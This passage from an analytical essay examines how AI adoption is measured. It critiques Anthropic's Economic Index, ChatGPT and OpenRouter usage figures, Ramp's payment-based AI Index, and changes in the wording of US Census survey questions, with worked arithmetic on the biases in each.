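Directive use rose by 12 points in the eight months to August 2025, perhaps because users had come to trust Claude with whole tasks. By November it had fallen to 32%, when the earlier pace would have taken it past 43%. Part of the August peak came from a change in labelling, because Anthropic had started classifying conversations with a newer version of Claude. When Appel and colleagues relabelled the August conversations with the older version, they classed 45% as automation instead of 49%. The new classifier may therefore explain half of the eight-point rise in automation since January.

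Automation was much more common on the API, at 77% of records in August 2025. The chat and API figures aren't fully comparable, because a chat record is a whole conversation and an API record is one prompt with its response, sometimes from the middle of a longer exchange. An API record that looks like complete delegation may be one step in work that a person is steering.

Claude Code also complicates the API figures, because it splits a programming job into many small calls and the classifier labels each as a separate task. By February 2026 Claude Code made up a large share of API records, and Anthropic explains the falling concentration of tasks in chat partly by programmers moving to Claude Code. But its figures for this shift are inconsistent. It reports that computer and mathematical tasks made up 35% of chat in February, but also that their share had fallen by 18% since August, which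 would leave about 30%.

Results from a single week also depend on when the sample is taken. Coursework fell from 19% of chat conversations in November to 12% in February, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. The Index doesn't publish totals, so we can't tell from these shares whether the amount of coursework rose or fell.

Anthropic last updated the Index in June 2026 and changed its methods more than before. It now samples conversations every day, so it can separate weekends from weekdays, and it combines data from the chatbot with data from Cowork, an agent for longer tasks. It also labels what each conversation produces. According to Anthropic, 93% of conversations had an identifiable output, most often an explanation (17%) or a document (15%). These changes make the new chat figures hard to compare with the older ones.

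The same edition shows why prompt counts are becoming a worse measure of use. The median conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, but the median Claude Code session for the same purpose had one human prompt. A writer who switched from chat or Cowork to Claude Code and wrote just as many posts would send 92% fewer prompts.

Anthropic also linked usage data to survey answers from about 9,700 users. About 30% of them worked in computer and mathematical occupations, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% were women. The sample excludes infrequent users and people who ignored the survey, so it doesn't represent all Claude users or workers in general.

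### Claude use per person

To compare countries, Anthropic divides each country's share of Claude conversations by its share of working-age people:

usage index = share of Claude conversations / share of population aged 15 to 64

In August 2025 Israel had the highest index, at 7.0, followed by Singapore at 4.6. The United States was at 3.62, India at 0.27 and Nigeria at 0.2.

The population in this formula seems to cover only part of the world, probably because Anthropic left out China and other countries where Claude isn't available. The United States had 21.6% of conversations, so an index of 3.62 implies that it has 6% of the working-age population, but its share of the world total is about 4%. With the whole world as the denominator, the American index would be above 5.

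This kind of index can't measure diffusion over time because it is relative. If everyone in the world used Claude twice as much, every country's index would stay the same. The index also doesn't separate how many people use Claude from how much each of them uses it. A country where 1% of people have 100 conversations each scores the same as one where 10% have 10 each.

Anthropic's country rankings look very different from Microsoft's. In Microsoft's data for the first half of 2025, the share of people using AI was about one and a half times as high in France as in the United States, but Claude use per person in France was about half the American level. The United Arab Emirates, first in Microsoft's ranking, isn't in Anthropic's top 20. Claude may be less popular in those countries than other chatbots.

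Unusual accounts can also affect the index. Utah had the second-highest use per person in the United States. Appel and colleagues found that a notable fraction of that use might come from coordinated abuse, although their checks suggested that this didn't drive the results.

In its January 2026 edition, Anthropic used the index to forecast when use per person would be equal across American states. The model assumes that each state moves towards the national average of 1 by the same proportion every quarter:

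ln(index now) = β × ln(index three months earlier)

The estimate of β was about 0.77, so a state with twice the average use would have 1.71 (2^0.77) times the average after three months and 1.09 times after two years. Allowing for uncertainty, Anthropic predicted that use would be roughly equal across states in two to five years. Using the February data, it revised the prediction to five to nine years.

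A forecast based on a three-month change is likely to be unstable. Random error also makes convergence look faster than it is, because a state whose August figure was too high by chance will usually seem to move towards the average in November. Countries did not converge, and the top 20 countries' share of population-adjusted use rose from 45% to 48%.

### How many people use ChatGPT?

OpenAI has reported that ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in July 2025 and more than 800 million in December. In September 2026, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) referred to "our collective 1.2B weekly users", without explaining what counts as a user or which products the total covers. The Chinese technology outlet 三易生活 (2026), in *OpenAI发布多个新品，ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿*, attributes the 1.2 billion to ChatGPT and gives a separate figure of over 35 million users, about 3% as many, for ChatGPT Work and Codex,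 OpenAI's agents for office work and programming.

OpenAI's count of 1.2 billion weekly users is higher than Microsoft's estimate for all AI services together, which is about 1 billion people (an AI User Share of 18.8% in the second quarter of 2026). Some of the difference arises because OpenAI's count is more recent, includes users younger than 15 or older than 64, and counts people with two accounts twice. But Microsoft counts anyone who used AI at all in its period, while OpenAI counts only people active in a given week, which should make Microsoft's figure higher. Microsoft's method therefore probably misses many users, most likely on phones.

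The main study of what people do with ChatGPT is *How People Use ChatGPT*, a September 2025 working paper by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues. It estimates that ChatGPT reaches around 10% of the world's adults. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary of the paper, gives the sample as 1.58 million messages from over 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and July 2025. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* describes the sample as 1.5 million conversations, which seems to confuse messages with conversations. According to the reference page *How People Are Using ChatGPT*, software filtered the messages for privacy before five automated classifiers sorted them.

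Practical guidance made up 28.3% of ChatGPT use, writing 28.1% and seeking information 21.3%. The United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* puts the total at over 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025. With 700 million weekly users, that averages about 25 messages per user per week.

Chatterji and colleagues found that personal use was growing faster than work use, but they studied only logged-in adults on consumer plans. When an employer buys company accounts, its staff's work messages no longer appear in this data, while their personal messages still do. The move to company accounts seen in the security companies' data could therefore explain some of the apparent shift away from work.

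The same gap affects OpenAI Signals, a quarterly series on consumer accounts. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) acknowledges that leaving out Codex and the business and education products understates use at work and in education. Signals ranks countries by messages per person. The Dominican Republic rose from 53rd to 44th in the first quarter of 2026, but Signals' rankings, like Cloudflare's, don't show how much use grew. The next edition, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), reports that among users who told OpenAI their age, those over 35 send a growing share of messages.

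The main source for business accounts is OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025), which combines usage records with a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies. Weekly messages in ChatGPT Enterprise rose about eightfold in a year, and the average worker sent 30% more messages. If both figures cover the same accounts, the number of workers using ChatGPT Enterprise rose about sixfold (8 / 1.3). Some of those workers had probably used ChatGPT through personal accounts before, so this isn't a sixfold rise in the number of people using AI at work. Workers at the 95th percentile sent six times as many messages as the median worker.

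### One API customer, any number of people

API records cover AI use that can't be detected by counting browser visits. If an insurer builds a claims assistant on Claude, a policyholder's visit looks like any other visit to the insurer's website, but Anthropic's servers log every request the assistant sends.

Anthropic may not know how many policyholders used the assistant. Ten thousand requests a day could come from 10,000 people with one question each, or from one programmer with a script that tests the assistant overnight. Either way, the records would show one customer. OpenAI reports that its number of API customers outside the United States grew by more than 70% in six months, but this figure can't be converted into a number of people. A new customer could be a student with a hobby project or an app with millions of users, and an app can gain a million users without adding to OpenAI's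 customer count.

Providers' own records also omit sales through cloud companies. The Index covers only API traffic that goes directly through Anthropic, so a business that switched to buying Claude through Amazon's Bedrock platform would disappear from the data even if its use of Claude stayed the same. OpenAI has also expanded through Bedrock. *OpenAI年度发布会实录*, by the Chinese technology writer 赛博禅心 (2026), lists a joint service for running agents there among OpenAI's September 2026 announcements. OpenAI also announced that people can now use their ChatGPT subscription inside 16 other companies' products, which could instead add to its user count without any visit to ChatGPT.

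Developers have no usage records for models that people download and run on their own machines. One provider's logs also don't show how many of its users use a rival. If one chatbot has 100 million users and another has 60 million, together they reach between 100 million and 160 million people.

### OpenRouter's 100 trillion tokens

Records from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to more than 300 models from over 60 providers, avoid the limits of a single provider's data. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens. They had details such as the model, the number of tokens and the country of the billing address, but not the text. A classifier sorted about 0.25% of prompts by topic, using at most the first 1,000 characters of each. These prompts came from users who had agreed to this in return for a discount.

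By late 2025, models that anyone can download handled about a third of all tokens. Programming had grown from about 11% of tokens to more than half, but programming prompts were three to four times as long as other prompts. If the same ratio holds for whole requests, programming would make up only about 22% of requests when it accounts for half of all tokens.

The OpenRouter data are probably not the representative cross-section of language model use that Aubakirova and colleagues call them. Developers have most reason to use OpenRouter when comparing models or switching between them, and a company with a contract for one provider's models has little need for it. Role-play accounted for more than half of the tokens on downloadable models, which also suggests an unusual mix of users. Aubakirova and colleagues list company use and privately hosted models as gaps in their data.

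OpenRouter's data are better for studying how fast developers move between models, although free offers can distort that too. Aubakirova and colleagues left xAI's models out of one comparison because xAI had offered them free for a time. Their table showing 14.4 trillion tokens for DeepSeek and only 1.7 trillion for OpenAI is also easy to misread. It appears in a discussion of downloadable models and doesn't include Anthropic, so it almost certainly leaves out OpenAI's main products.

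### Why tokens are a poor measure of adoption

Token totals are useful evidence because providers count them exactly for billing, but the number of tokens used per task can change greatly without any change in who uses AI. In Anthropic's June 2026 data, a typical work conversation that built an app used more than 15 times as many tokens as one that produced an explanation.

Reasoning is one cause of the growth in token counts. Many newer models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these count as output tokens even if the user never reads them. On OpenRouter, reasoning models went from a negligible share of tokens in early 2025 to more than half by the end of the year. The average response grew from about 150 tokens to 400, mostly because of reasoning.

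Repeated context often adds more. A model doesn't remember earlier requests, so the software usually resends the whole conversation with each new one. If every step adds 500 tokens, a job with n steps processes 500 × n(n + 1)/2 input tokens. Ten steps need 27,500 tokens, while 40 steps need 410,000, about 15 times as many. Providers often charge less for the repeated text, but it can still count towards the total. Agents increase this effect because they work in long loops, reading files, running programs and sending the results back to the model.

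The following example shows how tokens could rise tenfold at a company while the number of users rises by 20%.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1.2 |
| Tasks per user per month | 40 | 50 | 1.25 |
| Requests per task | 2 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Tokens per request | 1,500 | 4,000 | 2.67 |
| Tokens per month | 120 million | 1.2 billion | 10 |

In this example, the company's staff did 50% more tasks with AI, and each task took almost seven times as many tokens. None of these assumptions is extreme. On OpenRouter, the average prompt alone grew from around 1,500 tokens to over 6,000 in less than two years. The token total would be the same if the company had gone from 1,000 users to 10,000 with no other change, so we can't tell from the total whether adoption rose slightly or hugely.

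OpenAI's enterprise report shows a more extreme increase, with the average organisation using about 320 times as many reasoning tokens as a year earlier, while messages per worker rose by 30%. The starting level was close to zero, because OpenAI had released its first full reasoning model only in December 2024. OpenAI didn't publish that level, so readers can't tell how many reasoning tokens the average organisation used.

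Use can also keep growing after nearly everyone has adopted AI. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, AI agents that staff were working with logged six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even for non-technical staff, reading everything their agents wrote would have taken half the working week. Anthropic is not a typical employer, but if nearly all of its staff already use AI, almost none of the growth in use there can come from new users.

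## What do company payment records add?

A record of a payment for AI shows which company paid, when and how much, which makes it easier to interpret than a token total. The best-known series based on payments is the Ramp AI Index. Ramp, an American company that provides corporate cards and software for paying bills, publishes the share of its business customers that pay for AI each month and how much they spend on it.

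### From a receipt to an adoption rate

Suppose a dentist's office buys one ChatGPT subscription with its Ramp card and uploads the receipt. Software extracts the merchant's name and the items from the receipt and identifies an AI product. The office then counts as an adopter for that month. Ramp treats invoices and bank transfers the same way, and any payment for an AI product is enough, however small. The index is firm-weighted, so the dentist's office counts as much as a bank that spends millions.

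Taken literally, this rule would count a firm that pays for a year's subscription in January as an adopter in January only. Ramp doesn't mention spreading annual payments over the year when it describes its method, so the monthly rate may miss some paying firms.

Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* (2026) reports that adoption by this measure was 46.6% in December 2025. It reached 55.9% in September 2026. In *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, Ramp's lead economist, Kharazian (2026), put it at 56.8% for October, a rise of about one point a month since December.

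Ramp changed its method in June 2026, but this seems to have had little effect on the overall rate for earlier dates. Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* gave a rate of 44.8% for October 2025, up 0.9 points from September, which implies 43.9% for September. The current data imply 43.8%.

The figures for individual AI companies changed much more. VentureBeat (2026) reported in May that 32.3% of businesses had paid OpenAI in April and that Anthropic had overtaken it. A month later, Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* put OpenAI at 39.5%, down 0.1 points, and Anthropic at 41%, up 2.5 points. OpenAI was therefore still ahead in April by the new method, with 39.6% to Anthropic's 38.5%.

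New customers could account for some of the overall rise. Ramp's sample grew from more than 50,000 businesses in May, according to VentureBeat, to more than 85,000 by October. If the first 50,000 had stayed at April's 50.6%, a rate of 66% among the other 35,000 would have been enough to lift the total to 56.8%. That is possible, since 80% of customers with venture capital backing were paying for AI in March, according to Ramp's *As AI adoption crosses 50%, the tokenmaxxing economy splits off and up* (2026). But adoption rose in September in every size group and in six of the seven sectors that Ramp lists, so a change in the mix of sectors or sizes can't fully explain that month's rise. Ramp could settle the question by publishing the rate for a fixed group of customers.

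### Who Ramp's customers are

Software start-ups make up less than 10% of Ramp's customers, and the largest groups include professional services, health care, manufacturing and construction. But Ramp describes its customers as larger, faster-growing and keener on technology than the average American business.

JPMorganChase's *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026) tracked payments by 4.6 million small businesses with Chase bank accounts. By December 2025, 17.7% of them had paid for an AI service at least once. Among those with employees, the share was 26.1%. Ramp's rate for that month was 46.6%, even though Ramp counts only firms that paid that month, while JPMorganChase counts a firm permanently after its first payment. Both figures come from payment records, so misunderstood survey questions can't explain the gap. Chase's records may miss firms that pay for AI with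 another bank's credit card, but much of the gap probably comes from differences between Ramp's and Chase's customers.

Ramp suggests that researchers reweight its data by size and sector to suit their purposes. Reweighting helps, but it can't remove differences between firms in the same sector. In construction, 8.9% of JPMorganChase's firms had paid for AI by the end of 2025, compared with 43.2% of Ramp's in September 2026, and nine months of growth can't plausibly explain the gap. Accommodation and food has the lowest rate of the sectors Ramp lists, at 33.0%, so no weighting of those sectors could produce a national rate below that.

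Ramp's customers may also be younger than average, but the evidence that young firms adopt AI faster is weaker than it looks. JPMorganChase reports that businesses started in 2025 took about six months to reach 10% adoption, while those started in 2019 took 77 months. But if we count from the middle of each starting year, every group from 2019 to 2025 reached 10% in the second half of 2025. The difference in speed therefore mostly reflects when AI became popular, not how old the firms were.

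### How "Ramp businesses" became "all businesses"

The St. Louis Fed recently added Ramp's series to FRED, its public database of economic statistics. The summary in FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) cites the Ramp AI Index as showing that "more than half of all businesses" paid for AI in September, but the series is titled "Artificial Intelligence Adoption by Ramp Businesses: Overall".

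Descriptions of Ramp's figure gradually stopped specifying that it covers only Ramp's customers. Ramp's summary refers to 55.9% of "U.S. businesses on Ramp", but its table labels the row "All businesses", meaning customers of every size and sector. The FRED Blog's summary names the index but doesn't say which businesses it covers. The page's short description for search engines omits the index too, so someone who reads only that text can't tell that the figure comes from one company's customers. The post's caveats cover free tools and AI built into other software, but the post refers readers to the notes under the graphs for how well Ramp's customers represent American businesses.

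A forecaster who took Ramp's 55.9% as the national rate would start almost three times as high as the Census Bureau's 19.8% for early May 2026. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports both figures. A PYMNTS news report, *Corporate America's Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* (2026), makes the same mistake with spending. It describes the heaviest spenders as the top 1% of US businesses, but they are the top 1% of Ramp customers that pay for AI, or roughly 500 firms.

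### What payments miss and what they overstate

Payment records miss AI use that costs the employer nothing extra. A firm whose staff all use free chatbots, or pay for their own accounts, counts as a non-adopter. So does a firm that only uses AI bundled with other software. Ramp found that 4.3% of businesses paid Google for AI in December 2025, but acknowledged that this probably missed firms that use Gemini through their subscription to Google's office software. A Ramp customer that pays OpenAI with a card from another provider may also look like a non-adopter.

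Payments can overstate use too. Benaich points out that a company may pay for a subscription its staff rarely use. If a firm buys 100 seats and only ten people use them, an estimate of its users based on spending could be ten times too high. A firm where nobody uses AI can even be counted as an adopter because a forgotten subscription renews automatically.

Ramp thinks its results probably underestimate adoption, which is plausible for its own customers. But its customer base is unusual in a way that biases the figure upward as an estimate for American businesses in general. The comparison with JPMorganChase suggests that this upward bias is larger than the underestimate.

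### A few hundred firms and most of the money

In June 2026 Ramp began to focus on how much firms spend on AI, arguing that the share using it was "rapidly approaching 100%". If that share rose by one percentage point a month, it would take another three and a half years to reach 100% even among Ramp's own customers.

In October the median paying firm spent $16.32 per employee on AI. The median was $801 in the top 10% of paying firms and $10,200 in the top 1%, about 625 times as much as at the median paying firm. These figures leave out the 43% of Ramp customers that paid nothing. Including them would move the median down to about the 12th percentile of paying firms.

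Kharazian also reports that 1% of businesses produce 80% of the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Ramp observes only its own customers' payments, so this figure describes only the revenue in its data, a limit that Fortune (2026) leaves out. With revenue this concentrated, adoption and spending can easily move in different directions. If the other 99% of businesses doubled their spending, the total would rise by only 20%, and a 25% cut by the top 1% would cancel out that increase.

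The top 1% are mostly venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. Engineering teams account for 72% of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department. Growth in spending is therefore better evidence about software development at a few hundred companies than about the spread of AI through the economy.

The figures for such a small group are also unstable. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reported that spending per employee in the top 1% fell by 9.7% in August, from $7,976 to $7,205. Fortune repeated the finding in an article that quoted Kharazian on a "crack in the AI thesis". Ramp has since revised the August figure to $8,568, 7% above the original July figure, so spending did not fall in August unless Ramp has also raised the July figure by more than 7%.

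A falling median can also mislead, because it doesn't necessarily mean that existing users are spending less. Among JPMorganChase's small-business customers, median spending on AI dropped from about $80 a month per firm in 2022 to $30 in 2025 because many new adopters bought cheap subscriptions. Firms that had adopted AI in 2019 increased their spending from about $50 a month to $90.

### Cheaper tokens

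Ramp's token figures come from a separate sample of businesses that use its product for monitoring AI costs. According to Ramp's *AI Spend Management*, the product covers API use and enterprise plans, and businesses can use it without otherwise being Ramp customers. Between the weeks ending 25 September and 23 October 2026, token volume rose by 37.1% and spending by 8.9%, so the average price per token fell by about 21% (1.089 / 1.371 = 0.79). Ramp doesn't state whether it compares the same businesses in both weeks, so some of the growth in volume may come from businesses new to the sample.

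The average price can also fall without any price cuts if repeated text, which is discounted, makes up a larger share of tokens. Suppose new text costs $1 per million tokens and repeated text costs 10 cents. If repeated text rises from half of all tokens to three-quarters, the average falls 41%, from 55 cents to 32.5 cents. Ramp measured the same percentage fall between March and September, from $1.15 to 68 cents. Agents may have contributed to that fall by raising the share of repeated text, but OpenAI and Anthropic also cut prices in the summer, and some businesses moved staff to cheaper models.

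Comparisons of single weeks are especially noisy. Ramp's figures imply that spending on Anthropic's tokens rose by 28% between the two weeks and spending on OpenAI's fell by nearly 14%. For October as a whole, Kharazian reports growth of 0.5% for Anthropic and 2.1% for OpenAI.

### Do agents take Sundays off?

If agents increasingly worked without people, AI use might spread more evenly across the week. Stevens and Kharazian (2026) tested this with Ramp's token data in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*. Sunday's share of weekly tokens instead fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026. Perfectly even use would put it at 14.3%, and Sunday's share of card transactions was 6.5%. They concluded that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

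Agents probably used more tokens on Sundays even though Sunday's share of tokens fell. That only required total use to grow by more than 56%, and it probably grew by much more.

A change in the mix of customers could explain the whole decline. Ramp (2026) first offered token tracking in April 2026, so the data for late 2025 must come from records that businesses imported later or from an earlier sample. The sample has also grown quickly, from 1,300 businesses and 100 trillion tokens a month when Ramp launched the full product (Surana, *AI spend moves fast. Know where your next AI dollar is going*) to 2,900 businesses and 400 trillion tokens by November.

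If, for example, some businesses ran automated jobs evenly all week and the rest used 5% of their tokens on Sundays, the automated jobs would make up 52% of tokens in late 2025 and 14% in the third quarter of 2026. Total use would only have to grow 3.7-fold to produce that drop if the automated jobs kept using the same number of tokens. New customers with ordinary office hours could supply that growth without any existing customer changing its behaviour.

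Holidays in the last quarter of 2025 explain much less. Even if ten weekdays in a quarter had looked like Sundays, a normal Sunday share of 6.3% would have risen only to about 6.9%.

On the same assumptions, 86% of tokens in the third quarter of 2026 came from work that followed the office week, which fits Stevens and Kharazian's conclusion. But autonomous agents don't necessarily work evenly all week. A reader who replied to the newsletter version, *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Kharazian, 2026), pointed out that customers' requests arrive mostly on weekdays, so an agent that answered all of them without human help would still do little on a Sunday. This objection has become more important as AI has spread to customer support, whose share of classified spending rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. Another reader supported the conclusion, arguing that companies such as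 AT&T let agents work alone only once they are accurate enough, so the number of agents can grow faster than their autonomy.

Sunday's share also doesn't show whether people supervise their agents or only start them. An employee who starts ten agents on Monday morning and reads only their final results adds to weekday use, just as one who checks every step does. A better test would follow the same businesses through both periods and record who started each session and whether anyone reviewed the output.

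## Why do surveys give such different adoption rates?

Payment records and surveys give different AI adoption rates for American businesses, but the rates also differ from one survey to another. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen 2026), compares estimates from three surveys for the end of 2025. About 18% of firms used AI, about 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, and 78% of the workforce worked at firms that used AI. Counting workers instead of firms explains part of the spread, but how the questions were worded and who was asked probably matter more.

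| Survey | Who answers | What counts as use | Latest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey (US Census Bureau) | Businesses with employees | AI in any business function in the last two weeks | 25.0% of firms, late October 2026 |
| Real-Time Population Survey (US) | People aged 18 to 64, online | Generative AI for their job, with no set period | 41% of workers, November 2025 |
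| Survey of Business Uncertainty (Atlanta Fed) | Senior executives of US firms | Current use of AI at the firm | 78% of the workforce, November 2025 |
| European Union enterprise survey | IT managers or owners of firms with at least 10 employees | Current use of any of eight AI technologies | 20% of firms, early 2025 |
| McKinsey Global Survey | Staff at all levels in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one business function | 89% of respondents, May–June 2026 |

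The share of workers using AI has risen since Allen's comparison. In a similar survey in January and February 2026, *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that 43% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 32% in six European countries. The survey included people up to age 67 and left out anyone absent from work the week of the survey, so the two-point difference from Allen's 41% isn't a precise measure of growth. By November 2026, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, the Real-Time Population Survey and a Gallup poll were both heading towards 50%, while a survey by Hartley and colleagues showed a fall.

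### How the Census Bureau's question changed

The Census Bureau contacts about 200,000 businesses every two weeks, from a sample of 1.2 million. From September 2023 it asked them whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the last two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 3.7% to about 10% by late 2025, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). In November 2025 the bureau changed the phrase to "in any of its business functions". The first survey with the new wording gave a rate of 17.3%, according to the table of Census results in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

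Very little of that seven-point jump can be real growth. By Allen's figures, the old series gained 3.9 points in the year to September 2025. At that pace, a seven-point rise would have taken nearly two years. Under the broader question, the rate rose by about 0.7 points a month, reaching 24.6% by early October 2026.

The bureau then changed the wording again. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", as Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. Since 19 October the survey has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that the old name was AI. Willison (2026) quotes the full question in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* and wonders whether the change will affect the answers.

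So far the new wording doesn't seem to have affected the share answering yes, which was 24.2% in the first survey that used it and 25.0% in the second. The best comparison is with the survey 12 weeks earlier, which went to the same panel of businesses unless the bureau had replaced its sample in between, as it does once a year. The share had risen by 2.4 and 2.6 points from 12 weeks earlier, within the range of 1.8 to 3.2 points for the six surveys before the change.

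The share answering "do not know" may have changed more. It rose from 10–11% at the end of 2025 to 13.9% after the renaming, according to International Business Times UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026), which adds that nobody has established a link between the renaming and the increase. If 25% of businesses answer yes and 13.9% don't know, the true adoption rate could be from 25% to 39%. The rate among businesses that gave a definite answer is 29%.

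Even the date of a Census figure can cause confusion. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives a national rate of 19.8% for 3 May 2026, while Kent Applied lists 19.5% for that date and 19.8% for 19 April. The bureau seems to date each figure by the last day it collected answers, and Kent Applied by the last day of the two weeks the question covers.

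### Was the Census Bureau undercounting?

Ramp had argued for nearly a year that the official figures were far too low, and presented the new question as confirmation. It said the phrase "goods and services" in the old question confused respondents, such as software companies that didn't know how to answer. It also objected that the old question left out work like finance, sales and customer service, where businesses use AI heavily.

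The bureau's own tests, which Ramp quotes, support both objections. Some respondents thought the question didn't apply to them because they didn't think their business produced anything. Others answered no, then described using AI for hiring, accounting or project management.

Only the first group gave wrong answers. A consultancy that writes its reports with AI is using AI to produce a service, so if it answered no, the bureau undercounted. A factory that uses AI only to screen job applicants was right to answer no. The Census Bureau says the old wording focused on production rather than simple tasks like drafting emails, and Allen calls it a deliberately conservative measure of significant use. However, Bick and colleagues note that when the bureau announced the new wording, it suggested it had always meant the question more broadly.

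When the wording changed, the rate among manufacturers rose from about 5% to 12% in Allen's figures. Manufacturers probably knew that they produced goods, so most of that increase must come from uses outside production, which the old question excluded. In professional services the rate rose from about 23% to 33%, and confusion over the old wording may explain more of the increase there. The old series was therefore a poor measure of whether businesses used AI at all, but a more reasonable measure of whether they used it in their main line of work.

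The official rate nearly tripled in two years and grew by 68% in the year to September 2025, so Ramp overstates its case when it says the rate "refused to budge". Ramp's own rate is much higher, but it covers only Ramp's customers, so it doesn't measure the size of the undercount.

A Census economist told Ramp that changing the question would mean losing the ability to track growth since 2023. For example, in September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart of Census data that seemed to show AI use at large companies falling from about 14% to 12%. The bureau dropped the old question two months later, so we can't tell whether that fall would have continued. Under the new, broader question, use at companies with at least 250 employees rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October, according to Willison.

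Descriptions of a survey can also go out of date when its question changes. A one-page summary of *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, written by Census economists, still defines current AI use as use "in producing goods or services", although its latest figures come from the broader question.

### One question or a list of eight technologies

The European Union's survey instead gives firms a list of eight technologies, such as speech recognition and software that generates text, and counts a firm as an adopter if it uses any of them. Firms that use AI then say what they use it for. In early 2025, 20% of firms used at least one of the technologies, up from 14% a year earlier, but only about 4% used AI in production. The item for AI that generates images, video or sound was new in 2025 and may account for a little of the growth.

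Bick and colleagues used these answers to estimate how much AI use the old American question had missed. In Europe, countries where more firms use AI in production also have more firms using it for any purpose. Based on that relationship, they estimated that 34% of American firms used AI for any purpose in early 2025, when 7% reported using it in production. The St. Louis Fed concludes that the low American figures were largely due to the question. But when the Census Bureau asked about AI use in any business function that November, the rate was only half the 34% estimate.

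Bick and colleagues suggest that a list of technologies reminds respondents of uses that a general question doesn't bring to mind. They add that the European survey goes to people responsible for IT, who may know more about AI use at the firm. The European survey also excludes firms with fewer than 10 employees, but this doesn't explain the gap, because excluding them from the American data makes little difference.

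The projection is probably too high because it counts every firm that reported using AI in production as doing so in the narrow European sense. About 10% of American firms reported using AI in production in October 2025, and about 17% reported using it in any function a month later. If both answers were accurate, almost 60% of AI-using firms would have used it in production. But when the Census economists asked about 15 functions, the most common was sales and marketing, at 52%, and production was among the least common. Many respondents to the old question must have interpreted "producing goods or services" loosely and counted other uses too. For October 2025 the projection gives 45%, even further from the measured rate.

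Firms do report more AI use, however, when the questions are more detailed. In the Census Bureau's supplement, 18% of firms used AI in a business function, but 23% had workers who used it for their tasks. The European method would probably give a rate between 17% and 34% for American firms in 2025.

### Counting firms and counting workers

Imagine a town with 90 firms of 5 workers each and 10 firms of 200 workers each. AI adoption is 15% among the small firms and 40% among the large ones.

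| | Firms | Workers | Adopting firms | Workers at adopting firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 90 | 450 | 13.5 | 67.5 |
| Large | 10 | 2,000 | 4 | 800 |
| All | 100 | 2,450 | 17.5 | 867.5 |

The firm-weighted adoption rate is 17.5%, but firms that have adopted AI employ 35.4% of workers. Neither figure is the share of workers who use AI, which would be 17.7% if half of the workers at adopting firms used it.

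The employment-weighted rate also depends heavily on a few firms. If one more large firm adopts AI, the firm-weighted rate rises by one percentage point to 18.5%, while the employment-weighted rate rises by eight to 43.6%.

Employment in the United States is similarly uneven across firms. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of firms but employ 27% of workers, while firms with at least 250 make up 0.9% of firms and employ 56% of workers. Because large firms also adopt AI more, the Census adoption rate rises from 18% of firms to 32% when weighted by employment. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that workers use AI in their tasks at 23% of firms, or 41% when weighted by employment.

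Allen thinks the biggest reason for the gap between the Census Bureau's 18% and the executives' 78% is that the surveys sample differently and count different things. But weighting by employment closes only 14 of those 60 points. No other weighting by firm size could close the rest, because even the largest firms in the Census data had a rate of only 40.7% almost a year later.

Removing the weights from the executive survey doesn't make it comparable with the Census figure either. Bick and colleagues cite an analysis in which the 78% falls to 69% without weights. But 27% of the executives who answered work at firms with at least 250 employees, so an unweighted average still gives large firms far more influence than a count of all firms would.

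The Census figures also conflict with the worker survey. Not everyone at an adopting firm uses AI, so the share of workers who use it should be lower than the share who work at adopting firms. But the worker survey finds that 41% of workers use AI, while the Census figures put only 32% at adopting firms. The Census rate based on workers' tasks is also 41%, but the two sources would be consistent only if every worker at those firms used AI.

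The worker survey includes government employees, whom the Census survey leaves out. But the businesses' answers probably also miss a good deal of AI use, including use that workers don't mention to their managers. Allen doubts that hidden use is still a major reason for the gaps between surveys, because executives report such high adoption. That argument is weaker if the executives' figures are too high.

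### Who answers

The executive survey asks executives about their own use of AI before it asks about their firms' use. Bick and colleagues suspect that this leads some to count their own use as the firm's. Executives may also feel pressure to present AI as a sign of efficiency, as Allen notes. Soon after ChatGPT's release, by contrast, security worries may have discouraged firms from admitting that they used AI.

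High adoption doesn't imply heavy use. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) report a wider version of the survey, covering nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. They found that 69% of firms used AI, but that executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Similarly, 43% of American workers used generative AI in early 2026, but Bick and colleagues estimate that workers spent only 5.2% of all working hours using it.

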